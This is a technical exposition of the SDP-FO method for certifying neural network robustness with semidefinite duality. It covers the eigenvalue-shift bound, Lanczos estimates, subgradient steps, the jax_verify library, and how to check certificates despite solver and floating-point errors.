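Dathathri and colleagues avoid the projection by adjusting κ. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M(λ). If μ is negative, add |μ| to every κᵢ. This adds |μ| times the identity matrix, which raises every eigenvalue by |μ|, so the smallest one becomes zero and the condition holds. There are N + 1 entries in κ, so the bound rises by ½(N + 1)|μ|. If μ is not negative, no change is necessary. Both cases fit one formula:

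f(λ, κ) = c(λ) + ½Σκᵢ + ½(N + 1) · max(0, −μ).

Every choice of non-negative λ and κ now gives a valid upper bound on φ\*. A program can keep the multipliers non-negative by replacing any negative ones with zero after each step. There are at most about five multipliers per activation, so storing them takes memory proportional to N. The matrix M(λ) still has about N² entries, but the formula uses only one of its eigenvalues, which SDP-FO estimates during its search without storing the matrix. Since every value of f is an upper bound, the search can stop as soon as f falls below zero.

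Because of the factor N + 1, even a slightly negative eigenvalue can add a lot to the bound in a large network. At N = 10,000, a smallest eigenvalue of −0.001 adds 5, which can easily exceed the margin by which the correct class leads. Good multipliers must therefore bring μ very close to zero.

This explains why κ is useful even though it doesn't improve the optimum. For each activation, κᵢ weights the same constraint as the λ multiplier for the activation bound, so some optimal solution has every κᵢ equal to zero except κ₀, which corresponds to the leading 1. But during the search, raising a few κᵢ can remove a negative eigenvalue while loosening the bound much less than raising them all would. Dathathri and colleagues found that κ smooths the optimisation in this way, mostly in the early steps.

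### Bounds for the two-neuron example

In the two-neuron network with ε = 1, where a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂, the LP relaxation bounds z₁ + z₂ by 3 and the semidefinite relaxation by 1 + √2.

Give both quadratic ReLU constraints the same weight w > 0 and leave the linear ones out. The Lagrangian is

z₁ + z₂ − wz₁(z₁ − a₁) − wz₂(z₂ − a₂).

For fixed inputs, each neuron's part is a downward parabola in z. It peaks at z = a/2 + 1/(2w), where its value is (1 + wa)²/(4w). Since a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁ and a₁² + a₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂², the two peaks add up to

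1/(2w) + x₁ + (w/2)(x₁² + x₂²).

Over the allowed inputs this is at most

1 + w + 1/(2w).

Every positive w gives a valid upper bound on z₁ + z₂. With w = 2 the bound is 3.25, which is worse than the linear program's, and with w = 1 it is 2.5. The bound is lowest at w = 1/√2, where it equals 1 + √2, the exact optimum of the relaxation. Any w from ½ to 1 is enough to prove that z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.5, so a solver can stop well before it reaches the best multipliers.

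The eigenvalue form gives the same bounds when κ is chosen well. Take w = 1. The outputs range from 0 to 2, so the rescaled outputs are y₁ = z₁ − 1 and y₂ = z₂ − 1. The Lagrangian becomes

2x₁ − y₁ − y₂ − y₁² − y₂² + y₁(x₁ + x₂) + y₂(x₁ − x₂),

so c(λ) = 0 and, with rows in the order 1, x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂,

```
M =   0   2   0  -1  -1
      2   0   0   1   1
      0   0   0   1  -1
     -1   1   1  -2   0
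     -1   1  -1   0  -2
```

Start with κ = 0. The smallest eigenvalue of −M is −2, with eigenvector (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the shift gives a bound of ½ · 5 · 2 = 5. That is valid but worse than the 4 from interval arithmetic. With κ = (2, 2, 1, 0, 0), no shift is necessary, because for every vector v = (t, x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂)

vᵀ(diag(κ) − M)v = (t − x₁)² + ½(2y₁ − x₁ − x₂ + t)² + ½(2y₂ − x₁ + x₂ + t)².

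A sum of squares is never negative, so the matrix is positive semidefinite and the bound is 2.5, half the sum of κ.

Suppose a solver stops slightly early, with 0.9 in place of the 1. Half the sum of κ is then 2.45, but this is not a proven bound because the smallest eigenvalue is negative, about −0.067. The shift adds 0.17, which gives a proven bound of 2.62. So the inaccuracy loosens the bound slightly but does not invalidate it.

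### Why the dual has the same optimum

In the example, the best dual bound equals the optimum of the 2018 relaxation. Dathathri and colleagues show that this holds whenever both programs contain the same constraints.

The shift does not change the optimum. A pair (λ, κ) is feasible if diag(κ) − M(λ) is positive semidefinite. For a feasible pair, f equals c(λ) + ½Σκᵢ. For any other pair, f equals the same expression evaluated at the shifted pair, which is feasible. Minimising f over all non-negative multipliers therefore gives the same value as minimising c(λ) + ½Σκᵢ over the feasible pairs.

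Second, no dual bound is lower than the relaxation's optimum. Let P be any matrix that the relaxation allows, in rescaled activations, and let ⟨A, P⟩ be the sum of the products of corresponding entries of A and P. The relaxation's objective at P is at most

c(λ) + ½⟨M(λ), P⟩ = c(λ) + ½ΣκᵢPᵢᵢ − ½⟨diag(κ) − M(λ), P⟩.

For a feasible pair, the last inner product is non-negative because both matrices are positive semidefinite. The diagonal entries of P are at most 1, so the whole expression is at most c(λ) + ½Σκᵢ.

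Third, the primal and dual optima are equal. Dathathri and colleagues infer this from convexity alone, but that is not enough, because some semidefinite programs have a gap between the two. The optima are equal if the relaxation allows at least one matrix and the dual has a strictly feasible point, where every sign-restricted multiplier is positive and diag(κ) − M(λ) has only positive eigenvalues. Both conditions hold here. Any real run of the network gives an allowed matrix. For the dual, one can choose positive values for λ and then make every κᵢ large enough to keep those eigenvalues positive.

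The 2018 relaxation fixes the top left entry of P at exactly 1, which would allow κ₀ to have either sign. The dual above requires κ₀ ≥ 0, but this makes no difference because the top left entry of M(λ) is zero, so the positive semidefinite condition already rules out a negative κ₀.

Dathathri and colleagues state the ReLU's quadratic constraint as z(z − a) ≤ 0 in their main text, but their proof uses the equation z(z − a) = 0, as Raghunathan and colleagues do. An equation's multiplier may have either sign, so the dual minimizes over a larger set and its optimum is the same or lower. In the vector picture, the inequality lets **z** lie inside the sphere or on its surface, while the equation requires it to lie on the surface. Adding a component perpendicular to all the other vectors moves an interior **z** to the surface and changes only the entry P[z²] of P. With a linear specification, the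 two versions can therefore differ only if the longer vector breaks the bound on that neuron's activation.

### Where the eigenvalue form comes from

The idea of replacing a semidefinite constraint with an extreme eigenvalue is much older than neural network verification. Helmberg and Rendl used it for large relaxations of combinatorial problems in *A Spectral Bundle Method for Semidefinite Programming* (1997; journal version 2000). They objected that interior-point methods do not exploit the structure of such problems, whose matrices are huge but sparse.

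Their method applies when all allowed matrices have the same trace, meaning the same sum of diagonal entries. Among positive semidefinite matrices X with trace r, the largest value of ⟨B, X⟩ is r times the largest eigenvalue of B, reached when X puts all its weight on the matching eigenvector. The dual can then do without a semidefinite constraint. In the notation of Helmberg, Overton and Rendl (2014), in *The spectral bundle method with second-order information*, it minimises

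r · λmax(C − Σ yᵢAᵢ) + bᵀy

over unrestricted multipliers y, where C is the matrix of the objective and the constraints are ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = bᵢ. The function is convex but not smooth, because it can have kinks where two eigenvalues tie for the largest.

The verification problem nearly fits this form. The diagonal entries of its matrix variable are at most 1, so the trace is at most N + 1. With κ = 0, the bound f reduces to c(λ) plus ½(N + 1) times the largest eigenvalue of M(λ), or to c(λ) alone if that eigenvalue is negative. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation closely follows Helmberg and Rendl's. They also cite Nesterov's *Smoothing Technique and its Applications in Semidefinite Optimization* (2006). Nesterov replaced the largest eigenvalue with a smooth approximation and proved that a gradient method then reaches accuracy ε in on the order of 1/ε steps.

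This history led one reviewer to object when Dathathri and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The reviewer wrote that first-order methods for semidefinite programs were "not a novel idea at all" and traced them back to at least 2002. As the reviewer understood it, the paper differed from the 2018 work only in the solver and some heuristics to speed it up. The submitted version did not cite the literature on first-order solvers or compare its algorithm with any of them. The reviewer raised the score after reading the authors' reply, and all the reviewers agreed to accept the paper.

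The published version adds a survey of first-order solvers and calls the eigenvalue form a standard technique. Dathathri and colleagues claim its application to neural networks as their own contribution. The Lagrangian of a network consists of passes through its layers and operations on single activations, so multiplying M(λ) by a vector takes about as much computation as a few forward and backward passes. Ordinary deep-learning software can compute this product on a graphics processor, with memory proportional to the number of activations.

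## The SDP-FO algorithm step by step

Every choice of non-negative multipliers λ and κ gives a valid upper bound f(λ, κ) on φ\*, so certifying an image comes down to finding multipliers that make f negative. SDP-FO looks for them in much the same way as people train neural networks: it computes a gradient, takes a small step and repeats. For one image and one wrong class, the steps are:

1. Compute the activation bounds ℓ and u with a bound propagation method such as IBP or CROWN, and rescale every activation to run from −1 to 1.
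2. Define the Lagrangian 𝓛(x, λ) as a function in code.
3. Set λ to zero and κ to the best value for that λ, which has a closed form.
4. Estimate the smallest eigenvalue μ of diag(κ) − M(λ), and a unit eigenvector v that belongs to it, with the Lanczos method.
5. Compute f and its gradient with respect to λ and κ, treating v as a constant.
6. Move the multipliers a short way against the gradient, and replace any negative ones with zero.
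7. Keep the value of f from step 5 if it is the lowest so far. Go back to step 4 until the bound is negative or the budget of steps runs out.

Dathathri and colleagues' pseudocode differs from their formula for f in two ways. It omits the factor ½ in front of the κ terms, which leaves the bound valid but looser. It also applies the eigenvalue shift when μ is positive, which lowers every κᵢ by μ, or to zero if κᵢ is smaller than μ. This is harmless because the matrix stays positive semidefinite and the bound gets tighter. According to its documentation, jax_verify's *SDP Verification*, the published code implements the formula.

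### The Lagrangian as a program

The function in step 2 takes a value for every activation in the network, even if no real input could produce those values together. For each layer, it passes the given activations xᵢ through the layer's weights to get a, the vector of inputs to the next layer's neurons. It then compares a with the given xᵢ₊₁, scales each constraint by its multiplier and adds the results to the specification. Only neighbouring layers interact, and the operation that takes the most computation is an ordinary forward pass through each layer.

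SDP-FO uses JAX, a Python library that differentiates programs automatically, so users don't have to derive c(λ), g(λ) and H(λ) by hand. Since 𝓛 is quadratic in x, c is its value at x = 0 and g is its gradient there. To certify a different architecture or property, a user of jax_verify supplies a new Lagrangian function, the activation bounds and the shapes of the multipliers, and specifies which multipliers must be non-negative. The solver, whose core is about 100 lines long, stays the same.

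### Multiplying by the matrix without storing it

The Lanczos method never looks at individual entries of a matrix. It only needs a way to multiply the matrix by a vector. Write the vector as v = (v₀, v̂), where v₀ is the entry for the leading 1 and v̂ contains the entries for the N activations. Then

M(λ)v = (gᵀv̂, v₀g + Hv̂).

Computing g requires one gradient of the Lagrangian. H is the Hessian of 𝓛, the matrix of its second derivatives, so Hv̂ is called a Hessian-vector product. Automatic differentiation computes it by taking the gradient of 𝓛, taking its dot product with v̂, and differentiating the result again. According to Dathathri and colleagues, this takes about twice as much computation as a forward and backward pass.

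For a quadratic function there is an even simpler way to see this. The gradient of 𝓛 at x is g + Hx, so

Hv̂ = (gradient of 𝓛 at v̂) − (gradient of 𝓛 at 0),

which is the difference between two ordinary gradients.

A single layer z = ReLU(Wx + b) shows where the forward and backward passes come from. Ignoring the rescaling, its quadratic ReLU constraints add −Σ λⱼzⱼ(zⱼ − (Wx + b)ⱼ) to the Lagrangian. If the part of v̂ that belongs to x is p and the part that belongs to z is r, these terms contribute

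Wᵀ(λ ⊙ r) to the x part of Hv̂, and λ ⊙ (Wp − 2r) to the z part,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Multiplying by W is a forward pass through the layer and multiplying by Wᵀ is a backward pass. In a convolutional layer even W never appears as a full matrix, since the software applies the same small filter at every position.

### The Lanczos method and the memory it needs

The Lanczos method starts from a random unit vector. At each step it multiplies the latest vector by A = diag(κ) − M(λ), subtracts the components along the earlier vectors and rescales the result to length one. After k steps it has k mutually perpendicular vectors, which form the columns of a matrix Q. The small k × k matrix QᵀAQ has non-zero entries only on its diagonal and directly beside it, so its eigenvalues are easy to compute. The smallest eigenvalue is the estimate of μ, and multiplying its eigenvector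 by Q gives the estimate of v.

The method suits this problem because its estimates of a matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues usually converge long before its estimates of those in the middle. However, the estimate of μ is never below the true value, so the bound computed from it can be slightly too low. Dathathri and colleagues therefore recompute the eigenvalue exactly before reporting a certificate.

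Storing k vectors takes memory of order Nk. With N = 10,000 activations and k = 200 steps, that is two million numbers, or 16 megabytes in double precision (8 in single precision). Storing the matrix M(λ) would take 50 times as much. The five multipliers per activation, and the two running averages the optimiser keeps for each, add only 150,000 numbers, or 1.2 megabytes in double precision.

Memory grows linearly with network size only if k does not have to grow with N. Dathathri and colleagues have no proof of this, but a k far smaller than N was enough in all their experiments. On one of their convolutional networks, 200 Lanczos steps took about 0.1 seconds.

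### The subgradient

When μ is negative, the bound is

f = c(λ) + ½Σκᵢ − ½(N + 1) · vᵀ(diag(κ) − M(λ))v.

The eigenvector v depends on the multipliers, so differentiating f seems to require differentiating the whole Lanczos calculation. Danskin's theorem makes this unnecessary. If a function is the minimum of some expression over a set, its derivative is the derivative of the expression with the minimising point held fixed. Here μ is the minimum of vᵀ(diag(κ) − M(λ))v over all unit vectors, and v is the vector that attains it. A small change in v changes that value only to second order, so it drops out of the derivative. This leaves

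∂f/∂κᵢ = ½ − ½(N + 1)vᵢ²,

∂f/∂λⱼ = ∂c/∂λⱼ + ½(N + 1) · vᵀ(∂M/∂λⱼ)v.

Where two eigenvalues tie for the smallest, f has a kink and therefore no derivative. Any of the tied eigenvectors still gives a subgradient, which is the slope of a flat surface that touches f at that point and never rises above f.

The squared entries of the eigenvector v add up to 1, so their average is 1/(N + 1). A step raises κᵢ if vᵢ² is above this average and lowers it if vᵢ² is below. The derivative for λⱼ is the value of qⱼ when (N + 1)vvᵀ replaces the relaxation's matrix P. If this value is negative, the constraint qⱼ ≥ 0 fails and the step increases its weight λⱼ.

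In the two-neuron example, we keep the weights of the two quadratic ReLU constraints at w = 1, as before, and adjust only κ, starting from zero. At κ = 0, the bound is 5 and the unit eigenvector is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)/√2. With N = 4, the derivative is ½ − ½ · 5 · ½ = −0.75 for the first two entries of κ and 0.5 for the others. A step of size 1 raises the first two entries to 0.75. It would lower the others to −0.5, but clipping returns them to zero. The bound falls to 3.875.

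A second step of the same size lowers the bound to 3.33. The smallest eigenvalue now belongs to a different eigenvector, which points mostly along x₂. The third step raises the κ entry for x₂ and lowers the first two entries again. This makes the first eigenvector's eigenvalue negative again, and the bound rises to 4.24, although the best value for these weights is 2.5. Steps of a fixed size can keep overshooting like this. Since f is convex, a projected subgradient method converges to the optimum if its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The bound can still rise from one step to the next, so the program keeps the lowest value it has found.

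### The starting point

When λ = 0, the Lagrangian is just the specification. If the specification is linear, H = 0 and the best κ has a closed form. For a vector (t, x), the matrix diag(κ) − M gives the quadratic expression

κ₀t² − 2tΣgᵢxᵢ + Σκᵢxᵢ²,

where the sums run over the N activations. For fixed t this is smallest at xᵢ = tgᵢ/κᵢ, where it equals t²(κ₀ − Σgᵢ²/κᵢ). The matrix is therefore positive semidefinite exactly when κ₀ ≥ Σgᵢ²/κᵢ. The bound increases with κ₀, so κ₀ should equal the right-hand side, and what remains to minimise is

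½Σ(κᵢ + gᵢ²/κᵢ).

By the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, κᵢ + gᵢ²/κᵢ is at least 2|gᵢ|, and it equals 2|gᵢ| when κᵢ = |gᵢ|. The best choice is therefore κᵢ = |gᵢ| for every activation and κ₀ = Σ|gᵢ|. (Activations with gᵢ = 0 simply get κᵢ = 0.)

The resulting bound, c + Σ|gᵢ|, is the largest value the specification can take if every activation varies independently within its range. In the two-neuron network, the specification in rescaled activations is z₁ + z₂ = 2 + y₁ + y₂, so c = 2, two entries of g are 1, and the bound is 4. Interval bound propagation gives the same number. So for a linear specification, SDP-FO starts from the bound that follows from the activation ranges alone and improves it only by using the constraints.

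### Step sizes and the number of steps

The multipliers for different kinds of constraint behave very differently during the search. On the adversarially trained, fully connected MNIST network from the 2018 experiment, Dathathri and colleagues saw gradients of around 10³ for the quadratic ReLU multipliers, whose final values were around 10⁻². The factor N + 1 in the derivative, which is 1,135 for this network, probably accounts for much of the gradient's size. At the initial learning rate of 10⁻³, a plain gradient step would move such a multiplier by about 1, a hundred times its final value.

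They therefore used adaptive optimisers from deep learning, Adam for the fully connected networks and RMSProp for the convolutional ones. Both divide each multiplier's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so a typical step is about as large as the learning rate, whatever the scale of the gradient. But a step of 10⁻³ is still a tenth of a final value of 10⁻², so for the fully connected networks they also made the learning rate of these multipliers ten times smaller. SDP-FO gave meaningful bounds without this change, but the search was much less stable. The change was not needed for the convolutional networks.

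In all these experiments, the learning rate dropped by a factor of ten twice during the run. Runs had at most 15,000 steps for the fully connected networks, 60,000 for convolutional networks on MNIST and 150,000 for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. With 200 Lanczos iterations per step, the longest runs would involve 30 million matrix-vector products. At 0.1 seconds per step, they would take just over four hours. This is longer than any reported run, so the average step was probably somewhat faster.

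The κ multipliers mainly help in the early steps, so the program can later push all of them except κ₀ towards zero. Dathathri and colleagues tried adding the sum of these multipliers to the objective, and also fixing them at zero partway through. Each method improved the final bound only occasionally, and both are off by default in jax_verify.

The library's other defaults also require much less computation than the paper's settings. Its simplified solver takes 10,000 steps with 100 Lanczos iterations each, a thirtieth of the matrix-vector products in the longest runs above. For a convolutional network, these defaults may well give a looser bound than the paper reports. Another option, also off by default, replaces the smallest eigenvalue with a smooth average of the eigenvalues that gives most weight to the smallest ones, much like Nesterov's smoothing.

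### The jax_verify library and functional Lagrangians

DeepMind released SDP-FO in *jax_verify*, a collection of verification methods that also includes interval bound propagation, CROWN, the LP relaxation and a mixed-integer encoding. The licence lets anyone reuse and modify the code. Google DeepMind archived the GitHub repository on 21 October 2024. Anyone can still read and copy the code, but users now have to fix bugs and keep up with new versions of JAX themselves.

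The library also contains the method that followed SDP-FO, by many of the same people. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues introduced it in *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) to verify networks whose behaviour is partly random, such as Bayesian neural networks. In these networks, each weight is a probability distribution instead of a number, and the prediction is an average over those distributions. They replaced the multipliers with functions of a layer's activations and called the result a functional Lagrangian.

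The idea is easiest to see without randomness. Suppose layer k computes xₖ₊₁ = hₖ(xₖ), and the specification φ depends only on the final output x_K. Choose any functions λ₁, …, λ_K. For a real run of the network,

φ(x_K) = [φ(x_K) − λ_K(x_K)] + Σ [λₖ₊₁(hₖ(xₖ)) − λₖ(xₖ)] + λ₁(h₀(x₀)),

where the sum runs over k = 1, …, K − 1, because all the λ terms cancel. Now maximise each term separately, letting each layer's activations range freely within their bounds. The maxima add up to an upper bound on φ\*, and each of these smaller problems involves only one layer. If a layer is random, the average of λₖ₊₁ over its possible outputs takes the place of λₖ₊₁(hₖ(xₖ)).

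The bound is exact if λₖ(x) is the value of φ that results from starting at layer k with activations x, because every term except the last is then zero and the last is the original problem. That problem is no easier to solve, so in practice the functions have to be simple. Berrada and colleagues show that with linear functions, the best functional Lagrangian bound equals that of the LP relaxation. With quadratic functions, it equals that of the 2018 semidefinite relaxation, provided the one-layer problems are themselves relaxed to semidefinite programs. But a quadratic function of a layer with n neurons has a full n × n table of coefficients, so this version's memory use would no longer be linear, as it is in SDP-FO.

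Berrada and colleagues used linear functions in their experiments, with one exception, and did not run the quadratic version. On a Bayesian network for MNIST with 512 hidden neurons, the method proved robustness at a radius of 0.025 for 74.6% of the test images, compared with 60.2% for bound propagation. It took about nine minutes per image, while bound propagation took 16 seconds.

Other experiments concerned networks that should report low confidence on unfamiliar images, even when the images are changed slightly. The measure was the AUC, the probability that the network is less confident on a random unfamiliar image than on a random familiar one. For a CIFAR-10 network that switches off some neurons at random, SDP-FO raised the guaranteed AUC under attack from zero with bound propagation to 29.5%. Random guessing scores 50%, so this guarantee does not show that the network does better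 than chance.

The exception was a network with random noise on its input. Adding an exponential term to the function for the first layer raised the guaranteed AUC from 5.6% to 23.2%, because the exponential captures more of the noise distribution than just its average. So the choice of functions can matter a lot, though the guarantee is again weak.

### Faster solvers

SDP-FO uses a subgradient method, one of the simplest first-order methods. In the worst case, a subgradient method needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to come within ε of the optimum, compared with 1/ε for Nesterov's smoothing. Dathathri and colleagues suggested that the wider literature on first-order semidefinite solvers could offer improvements.

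Another method could replace steps 5 and 6 without changing the rest of the loop. The spectral bundle method of Helmberg and Rendl is a natural candidate because it keeps eigenvectors from earlier steps. In the two-neuron example, keeping the first eigenvector would have weighed against lowering the first two entries of κ again at the third step. *A Tuning-Free Primal-Dual Splitting Algorithm for Large-Scale Semidefinite Programming* (2024) addresses another weakness, the need to set step sizes by hand. However, splitting methods usually store the full matrix and project it onto the positive semidefinite matrices at every step, which would bring memory use back to order N².

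Low-rank solvers avoid this by writing P as VVᵀ, where V has only a few columns. Han and colleagues published a version for graphics processors in 2024. These solvers search for P itself, but an approximate P does not prove an upper bound, so they would also have to return multipliers. Even rough multipliers from any solver would work, because clipping them at zero and applying the eigenvalue shift gives a valid bound.

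For the same reason, a solver used here does not need a proof of convergence. *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (2026) presents a first-order solver written in Rust. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, generated machine-checked proofs that each of the solver's linear-algebra routines is correct, but the proofs do not cover convergence. In SDP-FO, poor convergence would only loosen the bound, whereas an error in the eigenvalue routine could produce a false certificate.

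Nobody seems to have published a version of SDP-FO that uses one of these general solvers. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) still solve their semidefinite relaxations on a 64-core processor with MOSEK, the commercial interior-point solver that Raghunathan and colleagues used in 2018. They describe the graphics-processor solver of Han and colleagues as promising and mention a bundle method as future work, but they tried neither. On small networks, where SDP-FO already comes close to the relaxation's optimum, a faster solver would mainly save time. On larger ones, it might also tighten the bound.

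## Checking a certificate without trusting the solver

For each specification, SDP-FO returns non-negative multipliers λ and κ. Anyone with the network, the specification and the activation bounds can then compute f(λ, κ) and check whether it is negative. This check is equally valid whether the multipliers came from a subgradient search, an interior-point solver, a buggy program or a guess.

By weak duality, any non-negative multipliers give a valid upper bound on φ\*, so the certificate can be checked without trusting the solver that produced them. Bad multipliers only make the bound too high to prove robustness, so tampering with them cannot make a vulnerable network appear robust.

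In the two-neuron example, the certificate for z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.5 consists of κ = (2, 2, 1, 0, 0) and a weight of 1 on each quadratic ReLU constraint. To check it, a sceptic computes the 5 × 5 matrix diag(κ) − M from the definition of the network, expands the three squares given earlier and compares 15 coefficients. The coefficients are all whole numbers, so the check can be done by hand.

To check a certificate for a real network, a program replaces any negative multipliers with zero, forms the Lagrangian, finds the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M(λ) and evaluates f. A network with 10,000 activations has at most about 50,000 multipliers per specification, which take up 0.4 megabytes. Whoever runs the check doesn't have to trust the solver, but still has to trust the activation bounds, the encoding of the network, the eigenvalue computation and the arithmetic.

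### Activation bounds and encoding

The bound is valid only if every activation lies between its limits ℓ and u. Suppose a faulty program reported that both outputs of the two-neuron network lie between 0 and 0.5. With λ = 0, the bound would be 1, although the true maximum is 2. The checker should therefore recompute the activation limits, which is quick with interval arithmetic or CROWN.

The encoding can also be wrong. A constraint with the wrong sign, or a layer with the wrong padding, gives a correct bound for a different problem. A quick way to look for such errors is to run the network on some allowed inputs, insert the resulting activations into the Lagrangian and check that 𝓛(x, λ) ≥ φ(x) each time. A Lagrangian with the signs printed in the paper by Dathathri and colleagues would fail this test. An encoding that passes may still be wrong, since an error may show up only on other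 inputs.

*TorchLean* (2026) addresses both problems inside Lean, a proof assistant, which accepts a mathematical proof only after checking every step. The user defines the network once, as a graph of operations. TorchLean uses that graph for both execution and verification, so there is no exported copy that might differ from the original. It implements interval and CROWN-style bounds. Where these are too loose, outside solvers can supply certificates for Lean to check.

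### The smallest eigenvalue

The Lanczos estimate of the smallest eigenvalue μ can be too high but never too low, so a bound computed from it may be false. For the two-neuron network at κ = 0 and w = 1, the true smallest eigenvalue is −2, which gives a valid bound of 5. If Lanczos starts from the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), its estimate is 0 after one step, −1.65 after two and −2 after three. The corresponding bounds are 0, 4.11 and 5. The first is false because z₁ + z₂ can reach 2. The second is true, but the calculation does not prove it.

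If the estimate exceeds μ by δ, the computed bound is too low by up to ½(N + 1)δ. Dathathri and colleagues measured this error on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with about 10,000 activations, trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial loss. The exact bound was higher than the Lanczos bound by 0.14 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. An eigenvalue error of only about 3 × 10⁻⁵ is enough to produce that average difference. On the same network, the average distance between the verified upper bound and the lower bound from PGD was 0.60, so the Lanczos error is small but not negligible. A search that stops when the Lanczos bound reaches −0.05 will often fail the final check. Continuing to about −0.3 would be safer.

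Dathathri and colleagues compute the exact eigenvalue behind each final figure with a full eigendecomposition in SciPy, a standard numerical library. On this network, the decomposition takes about 5 minutes, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for Lanczos. If all nine specifications of an image need it, the final check takes 45 minutes. On the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images, the decomposition took 2 hours, compared with 0.2 seconds for Lanczos. Both networks have roughly 10,000 activations, so size alone probably doesn't explain why the decomposition took longer on the decoder.

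A full eigendecomposition also needs the whole matrix in memory, so the final check takes memory of order N², even though SDP-FO's search for multipliers uses only linear memory. At 10,000 activations, the matrix takes 0.8 gigabytes, which fits easily. At 100,000, it would take 80 gigabytes, and if the time grew with the cube of N, the decomposition would go from 5 minutes to about three and a half days. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that even one exact decomposition may be infeasible for larger models.

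The decomposition finds all N + 1 eigenvalues, but the certificate only requires that none is negative. A checker could instead add slightly more than the Lanczos estimate of |μ| to every κᵢ and then attempt a Cholesky factorisation, which writes a matrix as LLᵀ with L lower triangular. In exact arithmetic, this succeeds only if the matrix is positive semidefinite, and the bound is then c(λ) + ½Σκᵢ with the increased κᵢ. At N = 10,000, the factorisation takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, or seconds on a modern processor. Adding an extra 10⁻⁶ to every κᵢ raises the bound by only 0.005. The factorisation still needs memory of order N².

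### Staying within linear memory

To keep the final check in linear memory as well, the checker can run Lanczos for longer and allow for its possible error. Dathathri and colleagues mention this option but did not need it. One of the works they cite, by Kuczyński and Woźniakowski (1992), gives a bound on the probability of a large error when the starting vector is uniformly random. Let s be the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of an n × n matrix. After k steps, the probability that the estimate is off by more than εs is at most

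1.648 · √n · exp(−(2k − 1)√ε).

With n = 10,001 and an allowed failure probability of one in a million, the 200 Lanczos steps used during the search guarantee an error of at most 0.0022s. Multiplied by ½(N + 1), this adds about 11s to the bound, which would ruin almost any certificate unless s is very small. Reducing the addition to 0.14s would take about 1,800 steps, or roughly a second at the speed reported above. The checker doesn't have to keep the earlier vectors because it needs only the eigenvalue. But the number of steps needed to keep the addition at a given size grows with the square root of s. If s is 100 rather than 1, keeping the addition at 0.14 would take about 18,000 steps, more than the number of rows in the matrix.

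The checker must draw the starting vector itself, after it has received the multipliers. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the eigenvector of μ, Lanczos never finds that eigenvector in exact arithmetic. Someone who knew the starting vector in advance could look for multipliers that make the two perpendicular.

The resulting certificate is probabilistic because the check is random, whereas randomized smoothing puts the randomness in the network. Repeating the check with a new random vector reduces the one-in-a-million chance of error. Proving such a checker correct in a proof assistant would be harder. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that verifiers with probabilistic guarantees still lack proof certificates, and that producing them will require formal libraries for probability theory.

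### Rounding in the check

Even the "exact" eigendecomposition uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds nearly every operation. By a pessimistic rule of thumb, the error in a computed eigenvalue is N times the relative rounding error times the size of the largest eigenvalue. For N = 10,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 1, the error is about 10⁻¹² in double precision, which moves the bound by less than 10⁻⁸. In single precision, which most people use to run networks, the error is about 6 × 10⁻⁴, which moves the bound by 3. The final check should therefore use double precision throughout, including when it forms the matrix.

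A rule of thumb does not prove that a bound is valid. *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming* (Jansson, Chaykin and Keil, 2007) gives a method that does, for general semidefinite programs. The method takes approximate multipliers from any solver and uses interval arithmetic, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, to compute a number guaranteed to be below the smallest eigenvalue. If that number is negative, the method corrects the bound by the product of that number and a known limit on the size of the primal matrix, which in the verification problem is the trace bound of N + 1. The result is SDP-FO's eigenvalue shift with an allowance for rounding.

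*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) addresses a similar problem with the norms of weight matrices. The usual method, power iteration, approaches the norm from below, which is unsafe for the same reason as Lanczos. Murray instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and ran it in double precision while tracking the rounding error. A machine-checked proof shows that the result is never below the true norm. The method is orders of magnitude faster than computing with exact fractions. But it repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose, so applying it to M(λ) would again need the full matrix.

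*Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* credits Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017) with an efficient test for positive semidefinite matrices, proved sound in the proof assistant Rocq, that works for a restricted class of semidefinite programs. The final check in SDP-FO is mostly such a test on one symmetric matrix. Nobody seems to have used the verified procedure for this check, and it is unclear whether it could handle a matrix with 10,000 rows.

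### The verified network and the deployed one

Even a perfect checker would prove a property of a network that computes with real numbers, but the network in use also rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They trained robust networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and constructed adversarial images that contradicted the verifier's results. They also misled the verifier CROWN, but had to alter the network's architecture or weights to do so.

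How much this matters depends on who made the network. Murray tested a certifier that computes in exact fractions and comes with a machine-checked proof. It bounds how fast the winning class's lead can shrink as the input moves, and certifies an image if the lead exceeds that bound times the radius. Murray easily found false certificates near the decision boundaries of three ordinary networks, but only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search around the certified test images found none at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

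Murray then altered the networks by adding very large biases that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in single precision. The altered MNIST network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of these, the search now found a misclassified image within the radius. On CIFAR-10, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. These counts are lower bounds because the search can miss counterexamples. A semidefinite certificate would have the same weakness, even if checked in exact arithmetic, because it also applies to the network computed in real arithmetic.

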